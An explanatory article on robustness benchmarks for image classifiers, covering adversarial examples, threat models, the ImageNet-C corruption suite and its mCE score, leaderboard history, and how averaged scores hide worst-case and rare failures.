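# Robustness benchmarks in machine learning: how worst-case concerns became averaged scores

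## What does it mean for a model to be robust, and what does a leaderboard do?

Robustness in machine learning is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from those it was trained and tested on. A model can be highly accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on unusual ones, or on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Robustness research began with concern about such failures, some of them very rare. From about 2018, much of the work came to centre on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets and scoring rules that a research community shares to compare methods. Most benchmarks report averages, which rare failures barely change, so it matters exactly what each score measures.

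### The image classifier and its inputs

The early robustness benchmarks mostly tested image classifiers, programs that take a picture's pixel values and return a label from a fixed list, generally with a probability. Builders train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until it labels most of a training set of labelled pictures correctly. They then run it on a test set of pictures not used in training and report its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. For much of the 2010s the standard collection was ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used in ImageNet's annual competition, which had 1,000 kinds of object, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for use during development and 100,000 test images.

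The school bus is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that Inception-v3, a Google classifier with 77% accuracy on ImageNet, easily recognised a school bus from the front but failed when the bus was upside down or too close to the camera. The front view is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data, so test accuracy is a fair guide to how the classifier will do on it. The other views are out-of-distribution. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. Alcorn and colleagues also rendered 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes in random positions and rotations. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in about 3% of poses. Drivers will never see many of those poses, so the figure is a poor forecast of accuracy on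 a road, but the classifier also failed on real photographs of objects in odd positions.

A shift in the data can lower accuracy even when it is hard to see. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, the same period and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the old scores almost exactly, which suggests that small decisions in cleaning the data had caused the drop.

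The bus could also be upright and facing the camera but in fog. Fog is a corruption, which is a change to an input that nobody chose in order to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test suite of ImageNet pictures with algorithmically generated fog, snow, blur and sensor noise applied.

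An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a classifier give a label of their choosing. With nearly invisible changes, they made the network AlexNet label every photograph in a set it had classified correctly, including one of a bus, as "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method and demonstrated it on a photograph of a panda. The classifier had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence; the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that it labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

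An adversarial example is defined by the intent to cause a mistake. The manipulation doesn't have to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. So the same picture of the overturned bus can be a case of either distribution shift or an adversarial example. It is distribution shift if the bus was photographed after an accident, and an adversarial example if a program searched through thousands of poses for one that defeats the classifier, as Alcorn and colleagues' program did.

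### Why anyone tests for this

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for studying defences against adversarial examples. The first is security, because people who gain from a system's errors will try to cause them. Spammers want filters to pass their messages, and malware writers want detectors to classify their programs as harmless. The paper treats the best-known case, a doctored road sign that misleads a self-driving car, as a weaker example because few real attackers would profit from it.

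The second reason is reliability, which matters even without an attacker. Odd inputs occur by chance, and random testing is bad at finding the rare ones that cause failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. An adversary who searches for failures is a better test. If a capable adversary tries hard and cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that inputs arising by chance will not either.

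The third reason is scientific, and concerns the gap between people and machines. By 2019 classifiers matched or beat people on several standard tests, yet small alterations to the input could push their accuracy down to the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that the two reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treat adversarial robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. (People are not immune. Under time pressure they too fall for some adversarial images.)

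Any test of robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker free to do anything could replace a picture of a bus with one of an ostrich. In work on images, the attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most a small number, ε (epsilon). Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow model of real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker.

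### Three quantities

"Average case" refers to performance averaged over a set of conditions, and "worst case" to performance under the most damaging condition in the set. That sounds clear enough until one asks what the set contains. Suppose a tester has n images and m permitted changes to each. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if the classifier mislabels image i under change j, and 0 if it gets it right. Then:

Average error = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

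Adversarial risk = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ eᵢⱼ

Full worst case = maxᵢ maxⱼ eᵢⱼ

The average error is the share of all image-and-change pairs that the classifier gets wrong. To compute adversarial risk, the tester finds the most damaging change to each image and averages the results over the images, whereas the full worst case involves no averaging. Carlini and colleagues write the general form of adversarial risk as E[max L(f(x′), y)], where f is the classifier, x′ ranges over all versions of the input x within distance ε, L is the penalty for answering f(x′) when the truth is y, and E is the mean over inputs. One minus the adversarial risk is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

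In an invented example with four images and three changes, a classifier labels all four unchanged images correctly.

| Image | Fog | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | wrong | right | right |
| Panda | right | right | wrong |
| Fire truck | right | right | right |
| Taxi | right | right | right |

Two of the twelve pairs are wrong, so the average error is 2/12, or about 17%. Two of the four images are misclassified under at least one change, so the adversarial risk is 2/4, or 50%. Since at least one pair is wrong, the full worst case is 1, or 100%. Each number is always at least as large as the one before it, because a maximum is never smaller than the mean of the same values. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) therefore treat adversarial risk as a lower bound on the full worst case and as a stand-in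 for it.

Adversarial risk is a loose stand-in for the full worst case because it takes the worst change for each image but then averages over the images. Suppose the tester adds 96 images that the classifier gets right under all three changes. The adversarial risk drops from 50% to 2%, but the classifier still gets the bus wrong in fog, and the full worst case is still 100%. A robust accuracy of 98% therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier will get every image right under these changes.

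The quantity a tester should measure depends on why they are testing. Adversarial risk describes the situation of a vandal who can alter whatever picture happens to come along. A malware author can choose both the program and its disguise, and needs only one combination that the classifier gets wrong. An engineer who worries about one failure in a billion is closer to the malware author's situation than to the vandal's. But the full worst case can't be used to rank models. Any real classifier makes an error somewhere, so if errors are counted as 0 or 1, every model would have a worst-case error of 100%.

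The maximum can also be placed elsewhere. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast their average-case measure with adversarial robustness, which they define by the worst single change applied to all images. In the table that gives a score of 25%, since fog alone and noise alone each spoil one image in four. This corresponds to a weaker attacker, but such attacks exist. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated single, barely visible patterns that fool a classifier on most images they are added to. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead proposed counting an image as failed only if more than a share ρ (rho) of its possible changes defeat the classifier. With ρ at 10%, the bus and the panda both fail and the score is 50% again; with ρ at 40%, both pass and the score is zero. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause much of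 the accuracy loss from training against the worst case. Their standard seems reasonable for changes that occur by chance, but less so against an attacker, who will look for the changes it leaves out.

### What a leaderboard does

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides such a benchmark into a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and the leaderboard. In the ImageNet competition, a typical case, the organisers released the test images but withheld the labels. Entrants sent their predictions to a server, which scored everyone by the same rule. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends such arrangements because impartial outsiders evaluate the models, but warns that communities which adopt them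 tend to focus on one accuracy figure and neglect a model's other strengths.

The score is an average error on the evaluation data. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it is also a sound estimate of the error on new data from the same source if the evaluation data is independent of the models, its items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A modest number of items is enough. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way, however complicated the classifier is. An average over corruptions is no harder to estimate once somebody has decided which corruptions to include and how often each should occur, because one can then sample images and corruptions and count the errors.

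In practice the independence condition fails first, because entrants tune their models against the same test set for years. This has done less damage than one might expect. Every model scored lower on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, but the ranking stayed nearly the same. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with final rankings, which used previously untested data, in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems goes further and calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, on the grounds that they carry over between datasets while absolute scores do not.

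None of this transfers easily to a worst case. A tester can try all three changes in the toy table, but a real attacker may move every pixel value anywhere within ε, which leaves far too many combinations to try. Sampling them at random does not help much, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. Their classifier was still right about half the time under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but it was always wrong under alterations roughly a sixteenth that size that were chosen to cause errors.

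Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference between adversarial changes and random noise with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction pushes the total the wrong way. If the weights have average size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, and its expected effect on the total is zero. If the weights are all about the same size, a typical random shift is on the order of ε × m × √n. For a digit image of 784 pixels, that is about 28 × ε × m, compared with 784 × ε × m for the attack.

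So the tester has to search for errors. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed attack may just have been too weak to find one. Uesato and colleagues point out that average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the true average, while risk measured by running attacks is biased downwards by an unknown amount. The robust accuracy that a paper or a leaderboard such as RobustBench reports is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

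The bias can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, Uesato and colleagues reported 75% accuracy for a defence called PixelDefend under the kind of attack its inventors had used. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, scored 47% under the same kind of attack. Under a stronger attack, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while that of adversarial training hardly changed.

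## How does a corruption suite turn robustness into one number?

A robustness score based on attacks is reliable only if the tester searches well for errors, but a tester who fixes the list of changes in advance doesn't need to search. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 3.75 million in total, and anyone can run a classifier on all of them and count the errors. In the dataset's notes, Hendrycks and Dietterich urge researchers to download the finished files instead of generating the corruptions themselves, so that results are consistent across groups.

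### The 75 corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and sorted them into four families. Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras.

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly coloured pixels that bit errors can cause.
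- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (the camera rushes towards the object).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

A program generates all the corrupted pictures, with some random variation so that no two have the same fog cloud. The mildest versions are hard to notice, and the harshest leave little to recognise. The families of corruption overlap slightly because the files are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage.

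The benchmark is meant to test how well a model handles changes it hasn't seen before. People handle such changes well, such as a new Instagram filter. Training on the test corruptions would defeat the purpose, since earlier experiments had found that networks trained on one kind of blur often failed on another. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discouraged it and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. Both versions supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) so that researchers could tune a method without using the test corruptions.

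The "surface variations" in the 2018 title were changes of style or subtype that leave an object undamaged. To test them, the authors collected Icons-50, 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. A network trained on every style except Microsoft's labelled 58.3% of Microsoft's icons correctly. When the authors instead held out one version of icons that had several, a network of the same type scored 97.2%. The 2019 paper dropped Icons-50 and added ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's predictions stay stable.

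### From 75 error rates to one score

Let Eₛ,c be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error for c adds up the five error rates and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

CE_c = (E₁,c + E₂,c + E₃,c + E₄,c + E₅,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE_c

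Researchers multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The division accounts for some corruptions being much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of images under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, any model could serve as the reference, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates.

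The paper gives the following values for ResNet-50, a standard network that had trained only on clean images.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 |
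| Frost | 82.7 | 75 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 |

The right-hand column adds up to 1,153, and 1,153 / 15 = 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7; the difference comes from rounding in the table.

Multiplying the two columns gives the actual error rates. ResNet-50 mislabels about 0.57 × 56.5 = 32% of images under changed brightness and about 0.89 × 82.6 = 74% under glass blur. Its error averages roughly 61% over all 15 corruptions, compared with 23.9% on clean images, so its score of 77 is not the percentage of corrupted images it gets wrong. A score can also exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4, although it is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images.

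### Lower scores, but the same fall

A classifier can lower its mCE simply by making fewer errors on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure, which subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ (Eₛ,c − E_clean) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The relative mCE is the average of these 15 values. It compares how far each model falls, whatever height it falls from.

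The two measures can rank models differently, as they do for JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to 60.7% on compressed ones, an increase of 17 points. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to about 47%, an increase of 23 points. ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes on compressed images, so its corruption error is 77. But compression raises its error by more than it raises AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 132.

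| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by 23 points while the relative mCE rose by five. This happened because ResNet-50's error rate is about 20 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and about 18 points lower on corrupted ones, so nearly all of the improvement on corrupted images comes from better accuracy in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed, and that classifiers people called superhuman were "decidedly subhuman".

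That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it has fewer correct answers to lose. If we instead measure the share of correct answers each model keeps under corruption, AlexNet keeps about 37% and ResNet-50 about 51%, which looks like real progress, though neither measure is obviously the right one.

The newer networks at the bottom of the table improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so the benchmark showed a difference in robustness that ordinary accuracy did not. The authors suggested that corruption robustness might be a better gauge of future progress than clean error.

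### What the benchmark was for

Before ImageNet-C, researchers who studied damaged images generally chose the damage themselves. One group had used impulse noise to break Google's image-labelling service, while others worked with blur or Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common dataset to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". One of their experiments shows why a broad test helps. When they ran a noise-removal filter over the images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. The filter helped with noise but slightly blurred everything else, so it could have looked like a success on a test made only of noisy images.

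They also had a precedent in speech recognition, where researchers had shared collections of noisy test recordings since 2000. Those researchers paid more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to audio designed by an attacker, because ordinary noise was common and still an unsolved problem.

The paper is explicit that this means measuring an average. It defines corruption robustness as

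E over corruptions c of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

which is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over corruptions according to roughly how often they occur in the world. (The mCE gives all 15 equal weight, which is a simplification.) For contrast, the paper writes adversarial robustness as

min over δ of P( f(x + δ) = y ), where δ is a change smaller than some budget b

In this formula, the minimum is outside the probability, so the attacker must use the same change for every image, like the weaker attacker in the earlier bus-and-panda example. Robust accuracy, the usual measure, lets the attacker choose a different change for each image, so it can never be higher than the formula's value. The formula is probably loose shorthand, since the text around it in the paper describes changes crafted for a particular image. No ImageNet-C score depends on it, but a reader who took it literally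 would underestimate the gap between the worst case and the average.

The abstract of the ImageNet-C paper states that the benchmark does not measure worst-case attacks, so it would be unfair to say that the paper absorbed the worst-case concern into an average unnoticed. The authors also complained that "robustness" had come to mean only adversarial robustness, and the speech tradition they followed is older than the literature on adversarial examples. The abstract's claim that ImageNet-C shows which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications is harder to defend. An engineer making that choice needs to know how often each corruption will occur and how serious a mistake would be, and the mCE includes neither. A car maker whose customers often drive in fog, for example, might sensibly pick the classifier with the worse score.

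### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P tests stability. Each item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding sideways one pixel at a time or getting gradually brighter. The flip probability is the chance that the classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next or, for noise, differs from its answer on the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate, which is 58.0 for ResNet-50. The score doesn't depend on the true label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer in every frame gets a perfect score.

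The most surprising result came from adversarial logit pairing, a defence against worst-case perturbations that other researchers had already broken. It was of doubtful use against attackers, but it reduced the flip probability by 41% on a small-image version of ImageNet-P, which measures average-case robustness.

### The template spreads

The method is easy to copy because it needs only a labelled test set and a program that damages the inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the first copies themselves, including CIFAR-10-C, which uses images of 32 × 32 pixels. They had warned in 2018 that results on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The small versions became popular anyway, presumably because they are much quicker to run. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of models that keep adapting to new images after training, still describes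 CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C among its field's benchmarks.

Other groups applied the idea to new tasks. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) extended it to models that locate objects in a scene, motivated by winter driving. MNIST-C covers handwritten digits, and ModelNet40-C covers 3D point clouds. The image benchmarks had themselves borrowed the idea from speech research on noisy audio.

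Later papers kept the name mCE but changed how the score was calculated. *From Code to Field* (2025) tested classifiers that diagnose disease in mango leaves. It used all 19 corruptions, including the spares, and replaced AlexNet with ResNet-101 as the reference model. An mCE of 100 in that paper means as many errors as ResNet-101 and is not comparable with an mCE from the original benchmark. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), a method for combining several models' predictions, also used 19 corruptions and reported an mCE 4.2 points below that of a standard ensemble. It also reported the difference between mCE and clean error, which makes sense only if its mCE is not divided by a reference model's error.

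The rule about training has also loosened. *AR2* (2025) repaired networks for one listed corruption at a time, which requires knowing the test corruptions in advance, and still reported its results as mCE. *BIRD* (2025) reversed the original protocol by training "teacher" models on the 15 test corruptions, passing their robustness on to "student" models, and testing the students on the four spare corruptions. This experiment is legitimate because the spare corruptions were new to the teachers too, but it doesn't measure the same thing as a 2019 mCE.

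### The falling score

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a leaderboard alongside the data and invited anyone who beat the best score to submit their result. An early copy lists the ResNet-50 baseline at 76.7 and Stylized ImageNet at 69.3. Stylized ImageNet repaints training pictures in the style of artworks so that a network relies less on surface texture. To keep the comparison fair, the leaderboard accepted only ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet data, and it marked whether each entry was a single method or a combination.

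A typical competitor is the method that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced. AugMix changes the training pictures in several steps:

1. It applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. It does this three times over and blends the three results with random weights.
3. It blends that mixture with the original picture, which keeps the image recognisable.
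4. During training, it penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and for two such mixtures.

AugMix excluded every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness and all forms of noise and blur. It cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from about 28% to 12%. In experiments with one network, the error fell from 26.9% to 17.0% with random variety alone and to 11.2% when blending and the penalty were added, which suggests that both steps contributed to the gain. On ImageNet-C, the mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4, with improvements on all 15 corruptions and a slightly lower clean error. The mean flip rate on ImageNet-P fell from 57.2 to 37.4.

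The baseline of 80.6 belongs to a ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.9%, the same clean error as the ResNet-50 that scored 76.7 in the original paper. Two networks with the same design and clean error thus differed by four points of mCE, about as much as some neighbouring entries on the leaderboard. AugMix improved on its own baseline by 12 points but on the official one by only eight. The leaderboard lists AugMix at 65.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed the problem with another entry and added a warning that its true improvement was larger than it appeared in the table. They also told readers to check the results on all 15 corruptions, because some methods improve performance on some corruptions and worsen it on others.

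In early 2020 *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reported that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise was enough to match the previous best score. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and speckle noise is one of the spares. A more elaborate version that trained against adversarially chosen noise reached 63. In June 2020 *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which passes training pictures through an image-processing network with deliberately disturbed internals. DeepAugment scored 60.4 alone and 53.6 with AugMix. The combination beat a network trained on about a thousand times as many labelled images. The paper also defended ImageNet-C as a fair proxy for real-world damage, which other researchers disputed.

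The best ResNet-50 score was still 53.6 in the August 2022 version of the leaderboard. Scores fell much further without the restriction to ResNet-50. By April 2021, a far larger network that adapted to the corrupted test images had reached 22. *DINOv3* (2025) reached 19.6 without such adaptation. Its developers trained a seven-billion-parameter network on unlabeled images, then froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top.

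| Date | Model | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7 |
| December 2019 | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 68.4 |
| June 2020 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 |
| April 2021 | Large network that adapts to the test images | 22 |
| April 2023 | DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3 | 28.2 |
| August 2025 | DINOv3 | 19.6 |

The models in these rows differ in network size, training data and image resolution as well as method. The set-up also matters, since DINOv2 scores 24.1 instead of 28.2 in the one that DINOv3's developers used. Still, in 2025 mCE could separate models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. SigLIP 2, a Google model that learned from images paired with text, was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%), but its mCE was worse, at 30.0.

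The score has little further to fall. Even a classifier that did as well on corrupted images as on clean ones would still make some errors, so its mCE would be above zero. Based on ResNet-50's clean error and AlexNet's published error rates, this floor is about 31 for ResNet-50, which scored 46 points above it. For DINOv3 the floor is about 15, and its score is less than five points higher. The calculation is rough because DINOv3 ran at a higher resolution than the older networks, but it suggests that corruptions which more than doubled ResNet-50's error now add only a few points to the error of the best models.

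One likely reason is that web images often have blur, poor lighting and JPEG compression, so a model trained on enormous numbers of them has already seen many of the test's distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) offers a new set of distorted images intended for such models.

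## What does an average over corruptions leave out?

Very different sets of error rates can produce the same average. Suppose one classifier mislabels 50% of images under each of the 15 corruptions, while a second mislabels 92% under fog and 47% under each of the other 14. Since (14 × 47 + 92) / 15 = 50, the two have the same average error. If the reference model has the same error rate on every corruption, they also have the same mCE. A car maker choosing between them would want to know how often each one fails in fog.

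### Good results cancel bad ones

In an average of 15 numbers, one of them has to rise by 15 points to move the result by one. Milder versions of the fog example appear in the table that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. VGG-19 has a better mCE than AlexNet, yet it makes slightly more errors than AlexNet on pixelated images. A version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, has a better mCE than ResNet-18 but a worse corruption error on three of the 15 corruptions:

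| Model | mCE | Glass blur | Elastic distortion | Pixelation | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 81.6 | 94 | 94 | 85 | 69 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 91 | 90 | 80 | 78 |

The mCE also averages at two lower levels. Each corruption error combines five severities, so a classifier that does well at four of them and fails at the fifth can score the same as one that gets steadily worse. Each of the 75 error rates is also an average over 50,000 images, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. If a classifier that used to recognise school buses in fog begins to miss every one of them, its fog error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, and its average error over all 15 corruptions by less than 0.01.

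### The reference model sets the weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any model could serve as the reference. The choice, however, can decide which classifier ranks higher. In an invented example, model A mislabels 40% of noisy images and 60% of foggy ones, while model B mislabels 60% of noisy images and 40% of foggy ones. Both have an average error of 50%.

| Reference model's errors | Model | Noise ratio | Fog ratio | Average |
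|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on noise, 50% on fog | A | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| | B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| 50% on noise, 80% on fog | A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| | B | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

B wins with the first reference and A with the second, although neither model has changed. Dividing by the reference's error gives more weight to the corruptions that the reference handled well. AlexNet did much better under changed brightness than under impulse noise, so an extra percentage point of error adds 0.12 to the mCE for brightness and 0.07 for impulse noise. Brightness therefore counts 1.6 times as much as impulse noise, a weighting that nobody chose and that results from the strengths of a network from 2012.

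People who measure the speed of computers met this problem decades earlier. In 1986 Fleming and Wallace argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that taking the ordinary average of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and they recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. With the first reference, models A and B then both score 0.775, from √(0.50 × 1.20) and √(0.75 × 0.80), and they also tie with the second reference. In general, the reference's errors scale every model's score by the same factor, so they can't change the ranking.

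The geometric mean also has a drawback, because one terrible result raises it less than it raises the arithmetic mean. The classifier that fails in fog has a geometric mean error of 49.2%, so it would rank above the classifier with 50% error on every corruption.

How much the reference model matters depends on how close the compared models are. For ResNet-18 to overtake VGG-19 with batch normalisation, the reference's error rate on the three corruptions where ResNet-18 leads would have to be roughly a fifth of its rate on the other twelve, which is unlikely. The reference can more easily change which corruption looks worst. The same VGG-19 has its highest corruption errors on glass blur and elastic distortion, but it misclassifies the largest share of images, about 81%, under impulse noise.

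### Failures too rare to show up

The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. If p is one in a billion and n is a million, the chance is just under 0.1%, the figure Carlini and colleagues give. A tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A million cars that each classify 30 camera frames a second would process that many frames in about 100 seconds, though one wrong label in one frame will seldom cause an accident.

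The same formula shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. The largest plausible p is the one that would give such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. This bound is still 3,000 times the rate in the example.

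ImageNet-C's 3.75 million pictures are 75 versions of each of 50,000 photographs, so they are not the independent trials that the rule of three requires. A classifier that easily recognises a bus in one version will probably recognise it in most of the others, so each further version adds little information. It is safer to treat each photograph as one trial, which counts as a failure if the classifier gets any of the 75 versions wrong. A perfect score then limits the failure rate to 3/50,000, or 60 in a million photographs. This limit is 75 times weaker than the 0.8 in a million that would follow if all 3.75 million pictures were independent.

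Testing on more photographs also doesn't show how a model handles kinds of corruption that aren't on the list. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had drawn their 15 corruptions at random from every kind that exists, a model that passed on all 15 could still fail on up to 18% of kinds, at 95% confidence. (The approximation 3/15 gives 20%, but it is less accurate with so few trials.) They chose the corruptions by hand, so even that limit doesn't apply.

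All of this assumes a perfect score, which no model has. A model with an mCE of about 20, like DINOv3, mislabels roughly 15% of the pictures, or more than half a million. A failure that happens once in a million pictures would add about four errors to that total.

### How often, and at what cost

Someone choosing a classifier for a particular job would like to know its expected harm:

Σ_c (how often corruption c occurs) × (error rate under c) × (cost of an error under c)

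The mCE uses AlexNet's error rates and a weight of 1/15 in place of each corruption's frequency and the harm from its errors. Comparing ResNet-18 with the batch-normalised VGG-19 shows how much this can matter. Multiplying their corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates shows that ResNet-18 mislabels about 57% of pixelated images and 64% of foggy ones, while the VGG-19 mislabels about 61% of pixelated images and 57% of foggy ones.

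Suppose a system's pictures are damaged only by pixelation or fog. VGG-19 has the better mCE, but ResNet-18 makes fewer errors if more than about two thirds of the damaged pictures are pixelated. When 90% are pixelated, ResNet-18's error rate is 58% and VGG-19's is 61%. But if an error in fog does ten times as much harm as an error on a pixelated picture, VGG-19 is the better choice for that same mix. Counting each pixelation error as one unit of harm, VGG-19 does 111 units per hundred pictures and ResNet-18 does 116.

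Benchmark designers rarely know how often each corruption occurs or how serious the resulting errors are, and both differ between users. One option is to report the worst result across corruptions, which requires no weights.

### Reporting the worst result as well

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test models that forecast quantities such as a wind turbine's power output from recent sensor readings. Their benchmark adds one of eight faults to the readings, among them drift, noise, sudden spikes, a stuck sensor and missing data, and divides each model's forecasting error by the same model's error on intact readings. The main score is the largest of the eight ratios, reported beside the error on intact readings and the error under the worst fault. They argue that, because they had no estimates of how often each fault occurs,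 an average would have assumed that all eight were equally important.

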